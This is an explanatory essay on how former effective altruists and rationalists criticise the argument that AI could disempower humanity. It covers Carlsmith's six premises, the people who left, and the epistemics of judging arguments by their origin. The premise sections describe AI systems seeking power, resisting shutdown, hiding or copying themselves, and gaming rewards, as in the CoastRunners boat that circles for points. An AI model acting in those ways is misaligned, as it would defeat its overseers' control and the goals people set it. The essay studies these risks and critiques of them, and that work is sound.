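# Critiques of AI risk arguments by former effective altruists and rationalists

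## The two communities and the argument that AI could end humanity

Members of two overlapping movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community, developed much of the argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Some former members now argue publicly against it.

### Two movements and one growing cause

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reason to find the ways of doing the most good. It took shape at Oxford, where the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can in 2009 to persuade people to give a substantial part of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser named for the length of a working life, followed in 2011. Both existed before the movement had a name. According to *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, a critical essay in Quillette, MacAskill complained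 to colleagues in 2011 that "do-gooder" was the best term they had, and after two months of debate they voted for the name Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement's moral starting point was the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to pull a drowning child from a pond has much the same reason to pay for the survival of a child far away. The typical early EA cause was therefore malaria nets, which cost very little and save the lives of people the donor will never meet.

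The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and the essays on probability, bias and clear thinking that he had been writing since 2006. AI was one of its subjects from the beginning. In 2000, Yudkowsky had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of very capable AI.

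LessWrong's readers took to effective altruism early, and rationalists also influenced the movement. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* lists MIRI's research as one of effective altruism's three roots, along with applied ethics and evidence-based philanthropy. The two communities have shared donors and a base in the San Francisco Bay Area, but they are distinct, and many members of each do not consider themselves part of the other.

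Effective altruism, a movement known for funding malaria nets, became so occupied with AI partly because of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the arithmetic behind this view in 2003. He estimated that if humanity could one day settle a large region of space, every second of delay loses a hundred trillion potential lives. He concluded that speed matters much less than making sure humanity gets there at all. By that reasoning, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost anything a donor could do for people alive today. According to MIT Technology Review, longtermism had moved from the fringe of the movement to its front by 2022.

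Another, shorter argument for prioritizing AI risk doesn't depend on people in the distant future. If very capable AI arrives within a decade or two, most of the people at risk are already alive. So an objection to longtermism may weaken one reason for putting AI risk above other causes, but it doesn't address how large the risk is.

The surveys show that the movement's priorities changed gradually. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that global health and poverty dominated the early rounds of the EA Survey, a recurring poll of the movement. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reports that respondents in 2022 rated global poverty and AI risk highest, with biosecurity close behind. Yet in the 2024 survey, at least half of respondents thought that each cause on the list deserved significant resources. Funding had not switched over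 to AI by 2022 either. Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna did most of their giving, had spent $260 million on risks from advanced AI between its founding and that year. GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, calculated that it had directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medication in 2021 alone.

The organisations shifted further towards AI than their members did. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 but still advised on many other areas. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would do little or no research into careers outside AI. Its staff said they were applying the same values to new facts, chiefly the speed of AI progress, and called the change a bet that might fail.

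As their focus has changed, many people who once called themselves effective altruists have started to say that they are "EA adjacent" or "people working on AI safety". This became more common after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors. Embarrassment explains some of this, and so does strategy, since a group that wants allies in government gains little from a niche moral vocabulary. Someone who has concluded that AI is the most important problem may also see no further use for a movement that exists to compare problems. However, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* that he still identifies as an effective altruist and not as EA adjacent. People can drop the label without changing any of their beliefs about AI.

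### Three technical terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, but writers use the term loosely. Some mean a system that can learn whatever a person can learn, and others mean one that can already do whatever a person can do. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) joked that the term sometimes means only "you know, the big AI thing".

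Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent. These systems are neural networks, which use a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. The parameters are set by a program rather than by hand. The program measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, and moves every parameter a small step in that direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The program corrects only the network's behaviour on the training examples, so it treats two networks that behave identically on those examples the same way, even if they would pursue different things elsewhere.

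Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Carlsmith distinguishes misaligned behaviour from incompetence. An AI that tries to make money for its owner but misjudges a share price is incompetent, though its objective is fine. Misaligned behaviour comes from the objective itself, and the system may carry it out very well. He compares it to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation.

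Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes two ways an AI system can acquire the wrong objective. In specification gaming, the developers write down a goal that differs from what they want, and the system learns the goal as written. OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a spot where it could circle indefinitely, crashing and catching fire, and scored more than it would have by racing to the finish. In goal misgeneralization, the system develops a goal that matches the intended one perfectly during training but differs from it afterwards. For example, a robot trained to find the exit in buildings where every exit had a green door might learn to look for green doors instead, and fail to find the exit in a building where that door is another color.

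### The six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, so this version of the argument comes from inside one of the movement's main funders. He set out to investigate six claims about what will happen by 2070, and to put a rough probability on each:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
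2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
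6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise is assigned a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplying these gives the probability that all of them hold. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5 per cent in 2021 and more than 10 per cent a year later. An objection that halves any one factor halves the total, so objections can make the conclusion unlikely without showing that any premise is false.

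Premise 1 requires less than AGI in some respects and more in others. The system must beat the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion, but it need not be good at everything. It must also plan, and its model of the world must be broad enough to cover its own situation, including what would happen if people tried to switch it off. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human Go players, plans its moves in the required sense but doesn't meet the other requirements, because its model of the world covers only the board.

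Carlsmith thinks people will have an incentive to build the dangerous kind of AI (premise 2) mainly because planning is useful. Running a company or a laboratory largely consists of choosing actions for their consequences, so a system that cannot do this can take over only part of the work. Splitting the job among narrow programs may not avoid the problem, because programs that separately propose business plans, forecast earnings and check the law could together act as a planner. Planning might also emerge as a by-product when developers train a system hard on something else, such as predicting text. But Carlsmith thinks that predictions that AI will need some human ability to perform some human task have a poor record, and he would take substantial comfort from learning that systems without planning could do the work just as well. He also says that muddled concepts of agency are one of the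 most likely reasons the whole argument could mislead.

Premise 3 matters most in disputes about alignment. It rests on the claim that whatever an agent wants, it will usually get more of it with money, computing power, influence and freedom from interference. A capable planner with a slightly wrong objective therefore has a reason to acquire these things and to resist being switched off, even if nobody designed it to seek power. The literature calls this instrumental convergence. It is a claim about incentives, and it leaves open how often real training produces agents that act on them. The phrase "attractive to deploy" also matters, because few customers would want a system that misbehaved openly in the laboratory. Premise 4 is that someone does deploy such systems and the harm is large.

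Premise 5 goes much further, since people usually notice a trillion-dollar accident and respond to it. Carlsmith answers that the AI system would resist their response. Unlike nuclear contamination, which spreads without trying to, a planning system that expects people to interfere has a reason to hide, copy itself or strike first. Whether that would be enough to overcome the human response depends on how quickly AI improves, whether smaller failures give warning, and what other AI systems humans have on their side.

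Premise 6 is a value judgement that many readers will grant without much thought. Carlsmith counts it as a catastrophe if humans lose power to systems they have failed to control, but he does not assume that humans should always remain in charge. All six premises could be true without anyone dying, so a critic who shows that AI would have no reason to exterminate us has answered the most frightening version of the argument but has not refuted Carlsmith's.

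### No canonical version

Carlsmith warns on his first page that his is not the only form of the worry. He relies less than some writers on a sudden leap in capability, on AI that rapidly improves itself, or on a single system that comes to dominate the world, and he tries to avoid assuming that an AI maximises a mathematical "utility function". Others treat one or more of these ideas as central. Hadshar gives a shorter argument, in which capable systems arrive, develop misaligned goals, seek power and disempower humanity, with no separate step for incentives. She also points to routes to catastrophe that need no power-seeking AI, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue with far more confidence in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People in the field are likely to disagree about which works a sceptic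 should read for the best statement of the case.

The argument exists in different versions, which makes every rebuttal harder to assess. Showing that AI will not improve itself overnight would weaken several well-known ones but barely affect Carlsmith's. Defenders can reply that the critic chose the wrong text, and sometimes they will be right. But an argument that survives because its premises were changed deserves less credit than one that survives with its original premises. By 2019 a few people close to the field, including Ben Garfinkel, were already suggesting that the premises had shifted in this way. Carlsmith accepts that they have shifted somewhat, but he thinks the core claim is the same: advanced artificial agents would be powerful, and with bad objectives they might have reason to disempower us. His version is the most useful to argue with, mainly because a critic can say which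 numbered step is wrong.

Former members have attacked several of those steps, as well as the donors, forums and habits of mind behind them, often in the same essay. It therefore matters whether each objection is to the claim about AI, and so would change the probability of some premise no matter who believed it, or to the people and institutions that make the claim. It also matters whether people who were still inside the communities had already raised the objection.

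## Who counts as a former member

A former member is someone who took part in the effective altruist or rationalist community and has since said that they left it or no longer identify with it. Neither community keeps a list of members or requires anyone to resign. People can give away a tenth of their income, work at an affiliated institute and post on the forums for years without calling themselves effective altruists. The person's own statement is the best evidence of a departure, because other people's opinions about who still belongs are often part of the dispute.

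Counting only people who called themselves effective altruists would exclude two of the clearest cases, Carla Zoe Cremer and the forum writer JWS, who had both been heavily involved. Cremer, who criticises how the movement makes decisions, wrote in Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that she had "always refused" to call herself an effective altruist. JWS wrote in a departure announcement, *On Stepping away from the Forum and "EA"*, "I never really claimed the label 'EA' for myself".

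### People who took part and left

Cremer's involvement is easy to document. Kinstler (2022) reports in *The good delusion*, an article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that she went to effective altruist gatherings in Munich, pledged a tenth of her income for life and became a public face of the movement in Germany. The magazine Stern profiled her in 2017, when she was 22. She later became a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Nick Bostrom founded to study existential risk.

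Her departure is harder to date. Kinstler writes that Cremer had stopped calling herself an EA by July 2020, when she published a forum post about the movement's insularity, but Cremer later said she had never used the label. In December 2021 she and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, released *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how the field studies existential risk. When they announced it, they described such critiques as coming from "early career researchers within the community". Cremer afterwards called the paper her "parting gift" to effective altruism.

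The dates don't establish that she was an employee of the institute when she wrote the paper criticising its approach. Kinstler places her there as a researcher in 2019 and reports that the institute was funding her doctorate in 2022, but neither fact shows that she was on its staff in December 2021. By the authors' own description at the time, the paper is criticism from inside, by someone who was leaving. She was a former member by the time the Vox essay was published a year later.

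Émile Torres is a simpler case, because supporters and opponents of their work agree on the outline of their history. The Wikipedia entry *Émile P. Torres* says that they identified as a transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to extend human abilities), longtermist and effective altruist for the first decade of their career, and wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technology and existential risk. Torres told Kinstler that they joined the community in around 2015 and were "very enamoured" at first. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay against Torres's ideas, also describes them as a former longtermist philosopher. Torres also held two short visiting positions, which alone would be weak evidence of membership: four days at the Future of Humanity Institute in July 2017, and about three months at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential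 Risk in 2019.

JWS was still urging reconciliation in early 2023. In a comment on Griffes (2023), *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, a forum post sharing Cremer's essay, JWS hoped she would not "completely disavow engaging with the community". JWS's farewell is undated, but JWS writes in it that the movement's enemies had defined it for about two and a half years, which suggests mid-2025 if the count starts with the collapse of FTX. The farewell lists many reasons for leaving: JWS is a virtue ethicist, has obligations to particular people that impartial maximising does not capture, has few friends in the movement and had stopped enjoying the forum. JWS's views on AI safety are "fairly unorthodox", but the farewell does not give them as the cause. JWS was more involved with AI safety professionally than before, and intended to keep giving away a tenth of their income.

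Ben Chugg joined the effective altruism club at Oxford while studying for a master's degree in mathematics, but lost confidence in the movement because of the numbers that longtermists use. Kinstler reports that he has disengaged but still donates to some branches of the movement and volunteers with them. He counts as a former member of the community, even though he still supports some of its work.

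Three other people announced on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that they had given up on the community. One, writing in early 2025, remembered effective altruism as mostly about global poverty, with AGI at its margins, and no longer wanted to belong to what it had become. Another described years of "growing apart" from the movement, which had shifted from concrete projects to speculative ones. The third had ended friendships and left every group chat with too many rationalists or effective altruists in it, after concluding that much of the community wanted money and power.

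| Critic | Part they took | Evidence of leaving | What they criticise | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla Zoe Cremer | Public face of EA in Germany; scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute | Stopped using the label by July 2020, according to Kinstler; called her 2021 paper a "parting gift" | How the field reasons and who decides; does not dismiss global risks | *Democratising Risk*, with Luke Kemp |
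| Émile Torres | Longtermist writer; contributor to the Future of Life Institute | Own account to Kinstler; Wikipedia and Asterisk agree | The ideologies behind the movement; has called for a moratorium on AI development | Essays against longtermism; the "TESCREAL" critique, with Timnit Gebru |
| Ben Chugg | Member of Oxford's EA club | Disengaged, according to Kinstler; still donates | Longtermist calculations | Forum post on longtermism |
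| JWS | Prolific EA Forum writer; donor | Own farewell, about mid-2025 | The priority given to AI safety; maximising ethics | *Against the overwhelming importance of AI Safety*, a series of posts |
| Forum writer, early 2025 | Active in a local group and online from about 2015 | Own statement of no longer wanting to belong | Predictions of AGI soon; the community's culture and conduct | The statement itself |
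| Forum writer who "grew apart" | Felt part of the community for years; rarely posted | Own farewell | Speculative priorities; no stated view on the size of AI risk | The farewell itself |
| Forum writer who left the group chats | Long-time participant in both communities | Own farewell | Greed and the race to build AI; thinks the risk is serious | The farewell itself |

The table would be much longer if it included people on the basis of rumour. JWS once drafted a list of people who seemed to be drifting away, including the forum writers Nuño Sempere and Nathan Young, "Elizabeth", and several others who had merely deactivated their accounts. The list gives no individual reasons. "Elizabeth" is presumably the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who quit effective altruism, but her inclusion doesn't show that AI risk had any part in her decision. The list also includes Oliver Habryka, who runs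 LessWrong. His case shows that leaving effective altruism may imply little by itself, since someone can leave and remain at the centre of the community where much of the AI risk argument developed.

Changing jobs is even weaker evidence of having left. Jessica Taylor used to work at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, but leaving it does not make her a former rationalist. Simon Jenkins, who founded an effective altruism group in Birmingham, told Kinstler that he had drifted away somewhat after failing for years to get a job at the movement's institutions. That may be a common way to leave, and it is unrelated to whether AI is dangerous.

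### Matthew Barnett and Mechanize

Matthew Barnett disagrees with most of the effective altruists who worry about AI. Some of them would call him a former member, but he says he isn't one.

Barnett worked at Epoch, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. In April 2025 he, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left to start Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data with the aim of automating the whole economy. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, called him a "sellout and traitor" on X. Barnett replied on the EA Forum that he was still an effective altruist "in the senses that matter". He still wanted to use evidence and reason to improve the world, to prioritise problems by their scale, and to give equal weight to foreigners and to animals. He complained that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value, although it depended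 on empirical assumptions he thought questionable.

The argument that followed was partly about money. Michael Dickens, another forum writer, accused Barnett of taking funding meant for AI safety and now using the results to speed AI up. After others objected, Dickens softened his account, saying the funders had paid for a better understanding of AI trends to make AI safer, not necessarily to slow it down. Barnett answered that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI, that Mechanize had separate funding, and that it did not plan to make meaningful use of tools or data from his earlier jobs. Chris Leong, also on the forum, thought "meaningful" could be interpreted broadly. He argued that the founding of Mechanize had damaged trust regardless of the grants' exact terms, because funders who want a range of opinions in forecasting now have to worry that a sceptic they hire will leave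 and accelerate AI.

Leong's point has some merit as a claim about what people owe their funders, but it doesn't settle whether Barnett had abandoned a belief. The evidence suggests that he hadn't. One participant in the discussion noted that Barnett had been arguing against slowing or stopping AI, publicly and at length, for at least two and a half years. Neel Nanda, who disagrees with Barnett about AI, thought Elmore's post was unreasonable and didn't object to Barnett calling himself an effective altruist, assuming he was sincere.

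Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said in a related discussion that he had co-founded Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risk as he learned more. He remained worried about concentrated power and about people gradually losing influence, but not very worried about a violent AI takeover. He also supported faster development, partly because he wanted his older relatives to live to benefit from it. Sevilla was close to the evidence and changed his mind without announcing that he was leaving any community.

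Barnett took part in effective altruism and says he still belongs, so his arguments count as internal dissent. If his conclusions were enough to class him as a former member, the same rule would exclude everyone who rejects the AI risk argument. The remaining members would then agree about AI by definition, and their agreement would not count as evidence.

### Leaving for opposite reasons

Elmore has quarrelled with much of the movement because she thinks it is doing too little to stop the danger from AI. She was a community builder at Harvard and worked on wild animal welfare before turning to AI. Forum writers who discussed her attack on Barnett disagreed about whether she was still a prominent member, and some called her campaign fringe by the movement's standards. One reported her saying that she was happy to burn bridges with the movement and its funders. That is not quite a statement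 that she has left, and in any case she thinks the danger from AI is real.

Several people in the table also do not dispute that AI is dangerous. The writer who left the group chats considered an AI turning on humanity "another very serious risk", with odds that were unknown but not negligible. This person left after seeing supposed altruists get rich from AI companies while the United States raced China. If that account is accurate, it is a reason to be more afraid of AI, because the wrong people would have the most influence over its safety. Torres wanted a moratorium on AI development. When Cremer and Kemp released their paper, they warned that choosing the wrong approach to existential risk "could end really badly".

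The person who wrote in early 2025 is the clearest example of someone who thinks the risk is overstated, at least in the near term. Their statement begins with strong disagreement with predictions of imminent AGI, then lists about ten other grievances, including sexual harassment, racism, jargon and the influence of LessWrong. We can't tell whether doubts about AGI alone would have been enough to make them leave. Chugg and JWS are closer to this writer than to Elmore, but both mainly dispute how much priority AI should get, and a person can reject that priority while accepting a fairly high probability of disaster.

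At most one of the seven clearly gives disbelief in near-term AGI as a leading reason for leaving, and that person had many other reasons. The number of departures therefore shouldn't be presented as a count of people who examined the AI risk argument and found it unconvincing.

### What a departure is evidence of

Sociologists of religion have faced a similar problem for decades, because much of the public testimony about controversial religious movements comes from people who left them. In his edited collection *The Politics of Religious Apostasy* (1998), David Bromley distinguished three roles a leaver can take. A defector negotiates an exit with the organisation, usually without a public fight. A whistle-blower reports specific practices to an outside body that can investigate or punish them. An apostate joins the organisation's opponents and tells a story of being drawn into something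 bad and escaping. Bromley argued that the role depends heavily on the organisation's standing in society. A movement with many organised enemies produces more apostates because those enemies can use their stories.

The categories fit these critics only loosely. Effective altruism has no authority that could grant permission to leave, so a writer who drifted away on good terms and kept donating resembles a defector only in manner. Cremer is closest to a whistle-blower, though no regulator was seeking her evidence. She reported specific practices and proposed specific remedies, such as protection for whistle-blowers and more openness about funding, and raised them with William MacAskill before taking them to Vox. Torres is closest to an apostate, a convert who became a full-time opponent. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined TESCREAL, an acronym for seven linked ideologies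 that include rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

Using the word "apostate" to dismiss Torres would misuse Bromley's categories, which describe how someone leaves and who wants to listen. They give readers reason to check for selective memory or a story shaped to please its audience, but a hostile witness can still be right. In May 2022 Cremer said on a podcast that effective altruism had a great hunger for power and was blind to it. FTX collapsed six months later. She has conceded that her warning was too general to count as a prediction, but she still showed better judgement than the people who were taking Sam Bankman-Fried's money.

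Selection is a bigger problem than bias because it would remain even if everyone who left were perfectly honest. Suppose a community has 1,000 members who all accept the AI risk argument, and 200 of them come to reject it. Suppose 5 per cent of the remaining believers leave, for reasons such as a new job or a quarrel, while 50 per cent of the disbelievers leave because they no longer see the point of staying. Then 40 believers and 100 disbelievers leave, so about 71 per cent of those who leave are disbelievers. At these rates, disbelievers will be the majority of those who leave whenever more than one member in eleven stops believing the argument, whether or not it is true.

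Whether the argument is true could still affect how many people reject it. For example, 200 might reject it if it were true and 300 if it were false, because false arguments survive scrutiny less well. In the second case 35 believers and 150 disbelievers would leave, so disbelievers would make up 81 per cent of leavers rather than 71. An outsider who knew only that most leavers were disbelievers could barely tell the two cases apart. Learning that a randomly chosen member had rejected the argument would be slightly more informative, because that is one and a half times as likely if the argument is false. Someone who began with 50 per cent confidence in the argument should drop to 40 per cent. They should not keep dropping at that rate for each further disbeliever, though, because members read one another's posts and don't make up their minds independently.

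A collection of farewell posts understates how convincing the argument is, and the same selection makes a survey of current members overstate it. In the first version of the example, 80 per cent of members accept the argument before anyone leaves, and 88 per cent of those remaining accept it afterwards, although nobody has learned anything new. In real communities, people who find the argument silly are also unlikely to join, which adds to the overstatement.

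Money and friendship affect who speaks up. Kinstler found that many disenchanted people would not let her name them, because they feared losing funding or professional opportunities. A spokesman for the Centre for Effective Altruism denied that the community would retaliate. Cremer wrote in Vox that a dozen effective altruists had thanked her privately for speaking publicly or confessed that they were afraid to. She and Kemp said that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of their paper. People who publish criticism despite these risks are probably sincere, and others probably agree with them but keep quiet. But most of this silent dissent seems to have been about power and funding, so it is not good evidence of hidden doubt about AI.

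Having been a member is most valuable when the dispute is over what happened inside. Cremer attended a trial day at Bankman-Fried's trading firm in 2018, saw an internal document that ranked people by their expected usefulness to the movement, and spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing for reforms. An outsider could not have reported those things first-hand, and readers have to decide how far to trust her account. (MacAskill, for one, disputes part of what Kinstler reports about his response.)

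Past membership adds much less to an argument that anyone can check, because whether the argument is right doesn't depend on who makes it. When Chugg wanted to investigate the mathematics behind longtermism, he turned to Vaden Masrani, a friend studying machine learning who had never been an effective altruist. Masrani concluded that the calculations had little basis, and his work helped convince Chugg.

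## Objections to the claim and objections to the people who make it

Chugg was questioning a claim, and Cremer was questioning the people who made it.

A substantive objection, if true, changes the probability of some premise of the AI risk argument, regardless of who holds it. A sociological objection concerns the people, institutions or motives behind the argument, and it comes in three kinds. A process objection is that the community forms its beliefs in a way that makes its agreement weak evidence. For example, if a thousand members all learned about AI from the same few writers, their agreement might be little more evidence than the writers' own opinions. A legitimacy objection is that too few people, with unusual values, decide what counts as a risk and what to do about it. A conduct objection is that the movement's actions have caused harm, perhaps including an increase in AI risk.

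### If strangers had made the argument

An objection is substantive rather than sociological if, assuming it is true, it would make any of Carlsmith's six premises less likely even if people with no connection to either community had made the same argument for AI risk.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of AI training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict. They argue that natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network. They think this gives developers much closer control over the values a system ends up with. If they are right, premise 3 is less likely, because building AI that never seeks power in unintended ways would be easier than Carlsmith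 supposes. The objection is substantive because its effect on premise 3 doesn't depend on anything Yudkowsky and Soares wrote.

The complaint that a handful of donors chose which risks the field would study is a legitimacy objection, because AI would be no safer if strangers had made the same argument without any donors. A conduct objection can even support the argument for AI risk. For example, a critic might say that the movement's warnings inspired people to found AI companies that now race one another. Such a race would make premise 2, about the incentives to build and deploy dangerous systems, more likely to be true, regardless of who is to blame for it.

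An objection can be the more important one even if it disputes none of the six premises. Someone deciding whether to donate, take a job or support a law may reasonably care more about who would gain power than about whether the risk is 5 or 10 per cent.

Some objections have to be split before the test is useful. One example is the gibe that clever people fear superintelligent AI because they overrate cleverness. Part of it is a process objection, about a bias that clever people might share. The other part is that intelligence is less useful for gaining power than they think. If true, this would weaken premise 5, the step from costly accidents to the disempowerment of humanity. A critic who proved the bias would still have to show that intelligence is less useful, perhaps by looking at how much power the cleverest people and organisations have gained.

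### The genetic fallacy

Defenders of the AI risk argument can reply that sociological objections commit the genetic fallacy. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a textbook entry, defines this as attempting to discredit a claim because of its origin when the origin is irrelevant to the claim. For example, the chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but benzene does have that structure. Every belief has some accidental history. *The Archimedean Urge*, an essay on similar doubts within philosophy, gives our birthplace and education as examples, and concludes that a contingent origin doesn't by itself make a belief false or unjustified.

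The origin of an idea is sometimes relevant to whether we should believe it, as Yudkowsky told his readers in 2008 in *The Genetic Fallacy*. We trust a move suggested by the chess computer Deep Blue, he wrote, because we understand the program that found it, although we can't search the possible games ourselves. In that case the origin is all the evidence we have. Experiments have since settled the structure of benzene, so it no longer matters that Kekulé got the idea from a dream. Where such clear-cut evidence is missing, Yudkowsky advised people to consider where an idea came from, and to distrust people with suspect motives who can offer no argument independent of their own authority. He endorsed Hal Finney's name for this, the "genetic heuristic".

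Readers can check only part of the case for AI risk themselves. Carlsmith gives reasons for each premise, so they don't have to take his word for the conclusion. But nobody can yet observe an AI system disempowering humanity, and his probabilities are judgements about how strong the reasons are. Readers without the time or training to make those judgements will give some weight to the fact that many clever people found the reasons convincing. They should give it less weight if critics are right about flaws in how those people came to be convinced.

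Yudkowsky added two cautions that apply to this dispute: people should be suspicious of accusations about the origin of beliefs they already dislike, and they should consider technical arguments, where these exist, before analysing the personalities involved. He also warned that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence", meaning that someone who loses faith in a source should re-examine everything they learned from it but not assume the opposite is true. A former rationalist who distrusts LessWrong therefore has a reason to reconsider their view of AI, but might arrive at the same view again.

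### Evidence about the thinker

Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for evidence about how well someone is reasoning. The main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* is a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, which impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. Pilots doing such calculations at that altitude reach the right answer only half the time. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel she has, yet many philosophers think she should become much less confident that she has enough.

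Someone on the ground with the same readings has no such reason for doubt. Likewise, the more of the AI risk argument a reader can check independently, the less it matters whether the people who wrote it were thinking clearly.

Losing a reason to believe something is different from gaining a reason to disbelieve it. Korman and Locke (2021) describe Nysha, who forms a belief about Namibia from a book and then learns that its author had no contact with the country and made things up. She should drop the belief, but she hasn't necessarily learned anything that suggests it is false. Philosophers call what she has learned an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater would be a reason to think the belief false, such as a report contradicting it from someone who lives in Namibia.

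In *Debunking Debunking*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) propose that a justification loses its force when a person learns that it is equally likely to be true whether the belief is true or false. In their example, Carlos hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student, then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. Carlos should return to his earlier opinion of Bob, which might have been quite favourable.

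*Going back* has an exact meaning in probability theory. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, a philosophy paper, considers an instrument that reports whether some claim is true. If *p* is the probability someone gave the claim beforehand and *r* is the chance that the instrument reads correctly, a positive reading should move them to

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

When *r* is one half, the formula gives *p* again. Someone who was 80 per cent sure that a wall was red, then saw it as red, then learned that their colour vision was no better than chance, should return to 80 per cent, and someone who started at 40 per cent should return to 40.

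A belief with a bad origin can also be justified by reasons acquired later. Bourget and Mendelovici imagine Gabby, who has never seen a ripe Gala apple when a random cosmic event gives her the unshakeable belief that they are red. She later sees plenty of them. Even after she learns about the cosmic event, her belief is still justified by what she has seen, although seeing the apples plays no part in causing it. Similarly, someone who first came to fear AI because their friends did may since have found good reasons for it, and a critic has to show that those reasons are also faulty.

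Some philosophers deny that higher-order evidence works like this. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has argued that Aisha should stay confident about her fuel while doubting that her evidence supports that confidence. Critics find this combination absurd because Aisha could then use her own conclusions as a record of success and convince herself that she had never been impaired. The dispute is hard to resolve, but it affects members of the communities more than outsiders. According to *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, doubts about the reliability of a thermometer or a friend cause no special trouble for standard probability theory, and the difficulties begin when people doubt their own reasoning. An outsider can assess the community's reliability much as she would assess a thermometer's. A member who hears that the group has bad habits of thought must also decide whether to trust her own judgment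 of that accusation.

### A biased search, in numbers

The comparison with Aisha fails in one respect. A biased community can change which arguments reach the reader, whereas hypoxia doesn't change Aisha's gauges. If other people have chosen what an outsider reads, she may reason well about all of it and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that AI will permanently disempower humanity. (All the numbers here are invented.) She then reads a persuasive argument that it will. She assumes that one person thought about the question and wrote down the result, and that such a person would produce an argument this persuasive 40 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 4 per cent of the time if it were false. The argument is ten times as likely to exist if the claim is true, so she multiplies her odds by ten, which gives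 10 to 19, or a probability of about 34 per cent.

Later she learns that seventeen people who wanted to prove the claim each wrote an argument independently, and that their friends passed on only the best one. If the claim is true, at least one of the seventeen would almost certainly have written something this persuasive. If it is false, each had a 96 per cent chance of failing, so the chance that at least one succeeded is 1 − 0.96^17, or about one half. The factor of ten therefore falls to two, which lowers the odds to 2 to 19 and her probability to about 9.5 per cent.

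The argument has not changed, and the reader may still be unable to find a mistake in it. With fifty writers instead of seventeen, she would end up at about 5.7 per cent. Adding more writers would bring her closer to 5 per cent but never below it, because a persuasive argument is never less likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false. A process objection of this kind moves the reader back towards her starting point but does not refute the claim.

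However, the reader's starting figure may have come from the community. If she got her 5 per cent from friends who are effective altruists, for instance, the objection could lower her estimate.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post described an important exception. If many people have searched hard for a good argument for a claim and found none, that is evidence against the claim. In the example, all seventeen writers would fail about half the time if the claim were false, but only about once in 6,000 times if it were true, so their failure would show that the claim was almost certainly false. That is far too strong for real life, because real writers copy one another's mistakes and a true claim about the future may not have a persuasive argument yet. On more cautious assumptions, a large and motivated community would fail to find a good argument 10 per cent of the time if the claim were true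 and 50 per cent of the time if it were false. Its failure would then lower the reader's probability for the claim from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent.

A critic can therefore use the community's size and enthusiasm against it only by examining the premises of its best argument and showing that the argument is poor.

### The critics' own motives

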